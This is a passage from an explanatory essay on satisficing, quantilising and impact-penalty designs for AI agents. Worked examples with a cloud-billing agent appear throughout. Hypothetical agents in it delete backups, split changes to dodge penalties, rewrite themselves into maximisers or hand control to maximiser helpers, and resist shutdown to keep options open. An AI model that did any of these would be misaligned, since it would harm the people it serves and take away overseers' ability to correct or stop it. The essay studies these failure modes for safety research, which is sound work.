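The quantiliser did much better than Q-learning in every case, but its results with one goal tile are odd. All three thresholds select the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupted one, so each should give an average of about 0.45. Values of 0.13 and 0.05 are too far below this to be chance, so the program probably wasn't choosing evenly between the two tiles. With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to what an even choice would produce. Individual runs varied greatly because an agent that picked the corrupted tile stayed there.

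The paper also recommends letting agents check a state's reward from other states when possible. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether showering is really so valuable. If an agent can learn about each state from more than 2k others, a majority vote always gives the true reward.

### Passing a target forward

Satisficing works well over repeated choices when one choice doesn't affect the next. Shinriki and colleagues mention a proof that, under certain conditions, the total expected loss of their satisficing rule stays below a fixed limit however many choices the agent makes.

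When decisions do affect each other, an agent with a target for the whole task has to work out what to aim for at each step. SatisfIA's method, set out in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, begins by calculating the lowest and highest expected totals that are still possible from every state. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each action, take the current target, or the nearest total that is still possible after that action.
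2. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
4. After seeing what happens, set a new target at the same relative position between the new lowest and highest totals.

Suppose the cloud agent has two decisions left, with the same five plans each time, and should save 70 in total. Choosing plan E first would bring the total to at least 90, while every other first choice can still lead to exactly 70, so step 3 gives E a probability of zero. The second decision depends on which plan the agent chose first.

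| First plan | Saving still needed | Second plan, using the closest match |
|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 70 | D or E, with equal probability |
| B: remove idle machines | 50 | D |
| C: use cheaper storage | 35 | C |
| D: drop one backup copy | 20 | B |

The expected total is 70 in every row. The project proves that this always holds if the agent's model of the world is correct and the original target was possible. The random choice in step 3 and the adjustment in step 4 both preserve the average, so the result follows by working backwards from the last decision.

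But an agent that does nothing at first has a 50% chance of deleting all the backups, since no other plan saves more than 50. Its total is then either 50 or 90. If the company wanted a total between 60 and 80, the agent would always miss, even though its average is 70, because the guarantee covers only the expected total. The algorithm also doesn't require the closest match in step 2. An agent that needed another 35 could choose randomly between doing nothing and deleting everything, with a 39% chance of deletion.

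The SatisfIA post acknowledges this problem and describes a simpler method that also hits any possible target on average, in which the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start and then either maximises or minimises throughout. An agent using this method to restore the climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The stepwise method allows intermediate actions but doesn't require them, so its safety depends on the extra criteria used to choose among actions.

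*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ranges and to several measures at once. One example is to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most €1 each. At each step, the agent shifts the acceptable range to fit what each action makes possible, and shrinks it if it is too wide. A wide range leaves more choices for later, while a narrower one gives the agent more freedom in its next action.

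The agent can pick one candidate action by any criteria, such as safety. It then picks others that would pull the expected total back towards the target, and gives the first candidate as much probability as the range allows. In the cloud example, it could prefer plan C at the first step because C changes little. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Dima and colleagues also require a known, correct model of the world, although early experiments with a single measure suggest that an agent could learn the quantities it needs.

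An agent can begin as a satisficer, with only a minimum, and acquire a maximum later, because its range of acceptable totals shrinks over time and the upper end can fall below the highest total still available. To act more safely over a long task, the agent could favour actions that make its total less variable, which would count against betting on plan E at the last step.

Another criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable an agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. If each action has only one possible result, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. An agent that can reach eight futures has a disordering potential of 3 bits, and one that can reach about a million has 20. An administrator's password would let the cloud agent bring about more futures, so the agent would have a reason not to acquire one,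 even if it didn't plan to use it. The researchers advise against minimising any of these measures outright, because each is also a proxy.

The end of a task can also change an agent's attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies maximisers with a budget that ends the task if it runs out. In its example, a user leaves an AI assistant when their accumulated satisfaction reaches zero. A moderately detailed answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average gain of 7. An extremely detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 4.5.

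Suppose the assistant has 10 points and one answer left. It can't lose more than those 10 points, so its averages become 8 for the safer answer and 9 for the riskier one, and it gives the riskier answer. The person it works for may still suffer the full loss. If there are more answers to come, survival is worth more, which gives the assistant a reason to be careful. These agents are maximisers, but a limited rule that ignored losses beyond the end of its task would have the same flaw.

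### Getting stuck and drifting

An agent that follows a local improvement rule can fail by refusing a temporary loss. Suppose moving the company's files to a new provider takes two months. In the first month, the company pays both providers, which costs an extra $10,000. In the second, it closes the old account and saves $50,000. An agent that accepts only actions that improve the current month will never start the move, while one that judges both months together will accept it for a net gain of $40,000.

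Being stuck gives some protection, because the agent also can't carry out a harmful scheme that begins with a visible loss. But this only helps when the harmful scheme happens to begin that way. Deleting all the backups lowers the bill immediately, so the rule allows it, even though it blocks a sensible move to another provider.

The rule can also make outcomes steadily worse if its baseline moves. Suppose the company's systems earn $100,000 a quarter, and skipping maintenance adds $5,000 in the current quarter but reduces earnings by $3,000 in every later quarter. Each quarter, the agent compares skipping maintenance with doing it.

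| Quarter | If the agent does maintenance | If it skips maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 |
| 2 | 97 | 102 |
| 3 | 94 | 99 |
| 10 | 73 | 78 |

Skipping maintenance beats the baseline by $5,000 every quarter. After ten quarters, however, the company has earned $915,000 instead of the $1 million it would have earned with proper maintenance, because each decision to skip maintenance lowers the baseline for the next one.

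Looking further ahead fixes the problem in this example. If the agent counted every later quarter up to the tenth, it would skip maintenance only in the last two. Keeping the first quarter's forecast as a permanent baseline would at least reveal the decline, though the forecast would gradually go out of date for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Neither remedy helps if the agent measures improvements badly. If it considered 50 changes like the one described earlier, which does $10,000 of harm but looks like an improvement 16% of the time, it would accept about eight. The company would lose about $80,000 but record savings of about $42,000.

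### Charging for slow damage

Impact penalties have to account for delayed damage. Suppose the cloud agent turns off the program that renews the backups, and the existing copies expire after 90 days. A penalty that covers only the next day's effects counts one changed setting. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on doesn't count the loss on day 90 either, because the copies will then disappear even if the agent does nothing.

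The penalty calculation has to cover at least 90 days from the original decision to include the loss of 500 units. Even then, the penalty may be too small if later effects are discounted. At a discount of 5% a day, a loss of 500 units in 90 days counts as only about 5 units today. At $1,000 a unit, the penalty for the agent's most destructive option is about $5,000.

A long series of small changes is less of a problem if the penalty is proportional to the size of the change. Two hundred and fifty changes of 2 units then incur the same total penalty as one change of 500. But other reasonable-looking designs give the agent a reason to split a large change into small ones. If the penalty is the square of the change, the single change incurs a penalty of 250,000, while the small ones incur 1,000 in total. If the company allows 2 units per decision, the agent can make all 500 units of change without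 breaking the limit. An allowance for the whole year would prevent that, though the agent might use it all in January and be unable to respond to a real problem in June.

A moving baseline can also make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose the penalty covers reversible changes as well, and the agent has to switch off a backup alarm while it moves files to cheaper storage. On Monday, the best plan is to switch off the alarm, move the files and switch the alarm back on. This plan saves 35 and leaves 2 units of change compared with Monday's situation, for a score of 33.

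On Tuesday, the files have moved and the alarm is still off. If the baseline is now Tuesday's situation, switching the alarm on counts as a change of 1 unit and saves no money, so it scores −1. Leaving it off scores 0, so the agent leaves it off. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best on Monday is no longer best on Tuesday even though nothing unexpected has happened.

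The designer could make the agent commit to Monday's plan, but then it couldn't react to news. Keeping Monday's baseline throughout would give the agent a reason to switch the alarm back on, but it can also lead agents to undo the useful part of their work, as with the vase on the conveyor belt. A simple solution for the cloud agent is to make a working alarm part of the task, but the designer has to think of the alarm beforehand.

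### Permissible acts that add up to a wrong

People can also do something bad through a series of acts that each seem permissible. A tired parent may skip a bedtime story on any given night, but a parent who skips every story for a year has neglected their child. Moral satisficing has this problem if it judges acts separately, because each act can be good enough when the whole series is not.

The size of the problem depends on how the acts combine. Suppose a person does 80% of the good they could on each of 20 occasions. If the results are added together, the person does 80% of the possible good overall. If each result multiplies the next, as when someone reinvests a charity's money, the person does only about 1% of the possible good.

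The comparison with quantilising fails because moral permission doesn't make an act more likely. A parent who is allowed to skip a story may still read one almost every night. A quantiliser raises the probability of a high-scoring action at every step, which is why four D's in a row went from very rare to almost certain.

A person's past choices can also change what they are permitted to do. After a week without stories, being tired is no longer a good enough excuse. A designer can build something similar into an agent by including its past decisions in the state or the base distribution. This is how the engineers' reluctance to drop the last copy protected the company.

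But the parent can tell that the child is unhappy, whereas the cloud agent measures only the savings. If it reviewed its whole record by that measure, it would rate all four months as good, even though all four backup copies were gone.

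## Would a limited agent build, or become, a maximiser?

During a long task, an agent may also be able to change how the remaining decisions are made, either by rewriting its own program or by writing a second program and handing the job over to it. If the new program is a maximiser, the limits on the original agent no longer protect anyone.

### A maximiser meets the threshold

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer has an easy route to its goal, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so

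expected score with a maximiser in charge ≥ expected score with a satisficer in charge

If a satisficer can reach its threshold, a maximiser in its place can too, unless others treat maximisers worse. Becoming a maximiser is therefore acceptable to the satisficer. It may also be the easiest acceptable action to find when the task is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite its own program.

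In the cloud bill example, suppose the agent can also choose plan M, which gives control of the account to a new program that maximises savings. The program deletes the backups, and M saves 90, so it passes the threshold of 30, as C, D and E do. Without M, an agent that picks with equal probability among the plans above the threshold destroys the backups a third of the time. Adding M raises this to half the time and lowers the agent's expected net value from −278 to −436.

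The title of Armstrong's post claims more than this argument proves. M is acceptable, but so are C and D, and the threshold doesn't favour any of them. As before, the result depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable plans.

A commenter on the post gave an example in which only a maximiser can reach the threshold. Sally the Satisficer is on a game show and wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because it meets her target, so her expected prize is (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 to get 10, which would raise the expected prize to 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

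Sally has this problem because she decides one step at a time. If she chose a complete policy before the toss, she could pick "turn down the 9" and leave her program alone. She would then act just like a maximiser in this game. In a game where several policies met the target, though, she would still choose among them in her original way.

Capping the score at 9 would also remove her reason to rewrite herself, since 9 and 10 would count the same. But an agent that maximises a capped score is already a maximiser, and would take the endless precautions described earlier. A target range works better. An agent that has to save between 30 and 60 can't hand the account to a program that maximises savings, because it would save 90. The agent could still hand the account to a program that maximises the chance of landing in the range.

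Another possible repair is to require the agent to keep its expected score above the threshold from then on. One reply in the discussion was that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expectation could never fall without new information.

Stopping the agent from editing its own code is also not enough, because it can build a separate maximiser that keeps working after the satisficer has stopped. Even a helper that isn't a maximiser could be dangerous, such as a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself. Armstrong accepted that a ban on building "a maximiser or something similar" would be very hard to write. One difficulty is that engineers also use optimising programs for harmless jobs, such as planning delivery routes.

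### Does a quantiliser keep its own rule?

Armstrong's argument is weaker when applied to a quantiliser. If one engineer in 100,000 would give an unsupervised maximiser control of the account, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in each decision. Taylor's theorem also covers any damage the new program does, as long as the hidden harm of an action includes all the harm that follows from it.

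This protection depends on such delegation being rare. Suppose the task is to write the next version of the cloud agent, and engineers write a quantiliser half the time and a maximiser half the time. The maximisers save more, so they fill the top tenth of the ranking, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 writes a maximiser every time. The theorem still holds, since the agent is only twice as likely as the engineers to write a maximiser, but the engineers' behaviour was already dangerous.

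A quantiliser has no special reason to write programs that also quantilise. It ranks programs by their expected score, so how a program makes decisions matters only through its effect on the results. The problem could be worse if the base distribution consists of random programs, because many of those that reach a very high score may do so by searching for it.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* sets out and rejects a more general argument that every agent will stop choosing at random as it becomes more capable. According to this argument, if an agent has a single utility function, a random mixture of options never has a higher expected utility than the best option in the mixture, so an agent that can improve itself has a reason to remove the randomness. The paper describes a kind of agent that would keep its randomness however capable it became.

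Such an agent considers a set of possible utility functions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. For example, suppose two storage plans each save 35, and one does 30 of hidden harm, but nobody knows which. If the agent always picks the same plan, its worst-case result is 5. If it tosses a coin to choose, its expected result is 20 whichever plan is harmful. It would do worse by its own standard if it replaced itself with a program that always picked the same plan, so it has a reason to keep randomising and to build helpers that do the same.

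Taylor's argument about an adversary justifies quantilising in the same way, but only if the designer has the right limit on the score's average error. If many policies in the base distribution lead to a maximiser being built, the true average error may be far higher than the designer's estimate.

Impact penalties have a similar problem with helpers. Suppose writing the program in plan M counts as 1 unit of change, and the program then makes 500 more. If the penalty covers only the agent's own commands, M scores 90 − 1 = 89 and beats plan D's 40. If it covers all the changes the agent causes, including the program's, M scores 90 − 501 = −411. The wider penalty is better, but it works only if the agent can predict what its helper will do.

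A penalty on changes in the agent's own abilities, such as attainable utility preservation, might also not apply when a helper gains power without sharing it with the agent. Turner does not claim that the method reliably prevents power-seeking.

### Why do most goals favour keeping options open?

A limited agent may also resist shutdown or seek power without creating a maximiser. An earlier theorem showed that, in many environments and for most possible goals, a maximiser would stay switched on and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends this result to many other decision rules, including satisficing.

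Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about X, Y or Z. Its goal gives the four outcomes the scores 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, so there are 24 possible goals. A maximiser accepts shutdown only under the 6 goals that give shutdown the 10. For each of these, swapping shutdown's score with that of X, Y or Z gives three goals under which the agent stays on, making 18 in total.

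Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing its goal in this way redirects its choice. In general, if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, then

share of goals that favour the larger set or neither set ≥ n/(n + 1)

Here n is 3, so the share is at least three quarters. The proof applies to any agent, maximiser or not, for which swapping the scores of two outcomes also swaps its chances of choosing them.

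| Decision rule | Goals that favour staying on | Goals that favour neither | Goals that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Take the lowest score | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Choose at random among scores of 5 or more | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Quantilise with q = 0.1, all four outcomes equally likely in the base distribution | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Quantilise with q = 0.1, shutdown 97% likely in the base distribution | 0 | 0 | 24 |

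The satisficer in the third row accepts only the outcomes that score 10 and 6. For half of the goals, shutdown is one of these outcomes, and the agent stays on half the time. For the other half, it always stays on. Averaged over all 24 goals, it stays on three quarters of the time, the same as the maximiser.

Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilisers assumes a uniform base distribution, as in the fourth row of the table. In the last row, the base distribution comes from trusted people, who accept shutdown 97 times in 100 and bring about X, Y and Z once each. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 then stays on at most 30% of the time, whatever its goal. The base distribution protects people here because it gives shutdown a high probability, but the agent may still resist shutdown up to ten times as often as the people it learned from.

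It also matters whether the base distribution covers actions or outcomes. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. An agent that typed random commands would probably achieve nothing, but one that picked a random final state for the company's computers would need control of most of them to reach it.

More capable agents may be easier to redirect. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game with many rooms, the early learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so rewarding it for something in another room has no effect. Algorithms that explore better can learn to collect whichever item carries the most reward, so they leave the first room for most choices of reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently capable training methods will produce agents that seek power in the real world,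 but they say their theorems don't prove that anyone will build such agents.

Heitzig replies that an agent should choose among acceptable plans by explicit safety criteria instead of at random. He was wrong to suspect that the counting argument assumed a random choice, since one of Turner and Tadepalli's theorems covers every rule, random or not, that depends only on the expected scores of the available options. But his conclusion still holds. His criteria would consider other features of a plan, such as how much control it gives the agent. Swapping the scores of two outcomes would leave those features unchanged, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent's safety would then depend on how well the criteria measure control.

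### What can a count of goals predict?

Critics doubt that we can learn much about real agents from these theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing shutdown in the earlier theorem about maximisers with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. Once the agent enters, it can never leave. With nine Dreamland states and X, Y and Z outside, three quarters of goals would favour Dreamland.

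The number of outcomes on each side is probably a poor guide to what an agent will do. If it were a good guide, designers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same and treat entering them like being switched off.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own goal, not on rearranged versions of it. Counting those versions matters only if slightly different training could easily have produced them, and the theorem doesn't address how likely this is. The theorem also doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice for power. Most people find money useful for nearly all their goals, but few would rob a bank, because they care about other things.

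These are good reasons not to read "three quarters of goals" as a 75% chance that a real agent will resist shutdown. But they don't show that satisficing works as a safety measure. One goal under which a satisficer would stay on is enough to show that a threshold alone doesn't make an agent accept shutdown.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power, but argues that it may predict less than it appears to. He considers maximisers with randomly generated goals. If one position offers every option another does, plus more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. But many real choices involve a trade-off, and some pairs of positions can't be ranked by power.

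One of his proofs uses two positions, which might be called "veto" and "boost". Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With the veto, the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. With the boost, it raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent's goal | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
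|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses the veto and the hard-to-please agent chooses the boost. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals therefore can't say which position it is more likely to seek.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximiser would want such power, unless it already expected a very good result or would have to give up too much to get it. When many agents compete and none can hope to dominate, Tarsney thinks the general tendency to seek power may be of relatively little use for predicting what they do.

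Tarsney's results don't directly cover satisficers. A satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold has no need for more power, although its rule doesn't forbid taking it. An agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, as people who want to build virtuous agents hope. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider this aversion no more likely than an attraction to power. But designers usually know something about those preferences, because they choose the training.

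### Can an agent avoid sure losses without maximising?

Some researchers argue that agents face pressure to maximise because those that don't will suffer losses. The usual example is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off.

Suppose an agent prefers storage provider X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. It starts with X and pays $1 to change to Z, then $1 to change to Y, then $1 to change back to X. It now has the provider it started with and $3 less. Someone can keep offering these trades until the agent runs out of money.

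Limited agents don't need to have circular preferences like these, but they may have incomplete ones. An agent's preferences are incomplete if it ranks neither of two options above the other and doesn't regard them as exactly equal either. For example, the cloud agent may have no way to weigh savings against better protection for customer records. A money pump can then work as follows:

1. The agent has a plan that saves $35,000, with ordinary protection.
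2. A trader offers a plan that saves nothing but has better protection. The agent ranks neither plan above the other, so it may accept.
3. The trader then offers a plan that saves $34,000, with ordinary protection. The agent can't rank this against better protection either, so again it may accept.

The agent has given up $1,000 for nothing. The trader can repeat the trick until the savings are so low that the agent clearly prefers better protection. This couldn't happen if the agent valued better protection exactly as much as a $35,000 saving, because it would then prefer better protection to a $34,000 saving.

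The agent's preferences permit every trade in this series but don't require any of them. It can therefore avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up a saving of $35,000 with ordinary protection, it refuses a saving of $34,000 with the same protection. The agent has to remember what it turned down, but it still doesn't have to rank savings against protection. If it knows the offers in advance, it can instead choose a policy for the whole series that doesn't end with $34,000.

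The extra rule makes the agent less flexible. Each option it turns down limits what it can accept later, so over a long series its choices may look more and more like those of an agent that can rank every option. A helper that doesn't inherit the record of past refusals could fall for the trick again.

A satisficer can lose money in a similar way. Suppose the cloud agent has plan D, which saves $50,000, and its threshold is $30,000. A trader could offer nearly identical plans that each save $1,000 less than the last, and the agent might accept them until it was saving only $30,000. It would refuse the next offer, so its total loss could not exceed $20,000.

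Whether the agent has lost anything by its own standard depends on what "satisficer" means, a point also disputed in the discussion of Armstrong's post. If the agent regards all savings above 30 as equal, only the company is worse off. If it prefers larger savings but is willing to settle for less, it can refuse to swap its current plan for a worse one. An agent that followed this rule and started with plan C would still have no need to look for D, let alone E. So an agent can avoid sure losses without searching for the best plan.

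According to another version of the argument for maximising, optimisation during training will penalise and eventually eliminate agents that are open to sure losses, so any sufficiently optimised agent will behave like an expected utility maximiser. Tarsney is sceptical and cites critical work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. For the argument to succeed, agents would have to incur such losses often enough during training to matter. Training would also have to correct the problem by producing a maximiser, even though an agent could avoid at least some of these losses by remembering which options it had turned down.

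Even if training produced agents that behaved like expected utility maximisers, they might maximise something other than the proxy score. For example, an agent could consistently place a high value on accepting shutdown or leaving other people's files alone. To avoid sure losses, an agent's choices must be consistent with each other, but this doesn't determine what the agent values.
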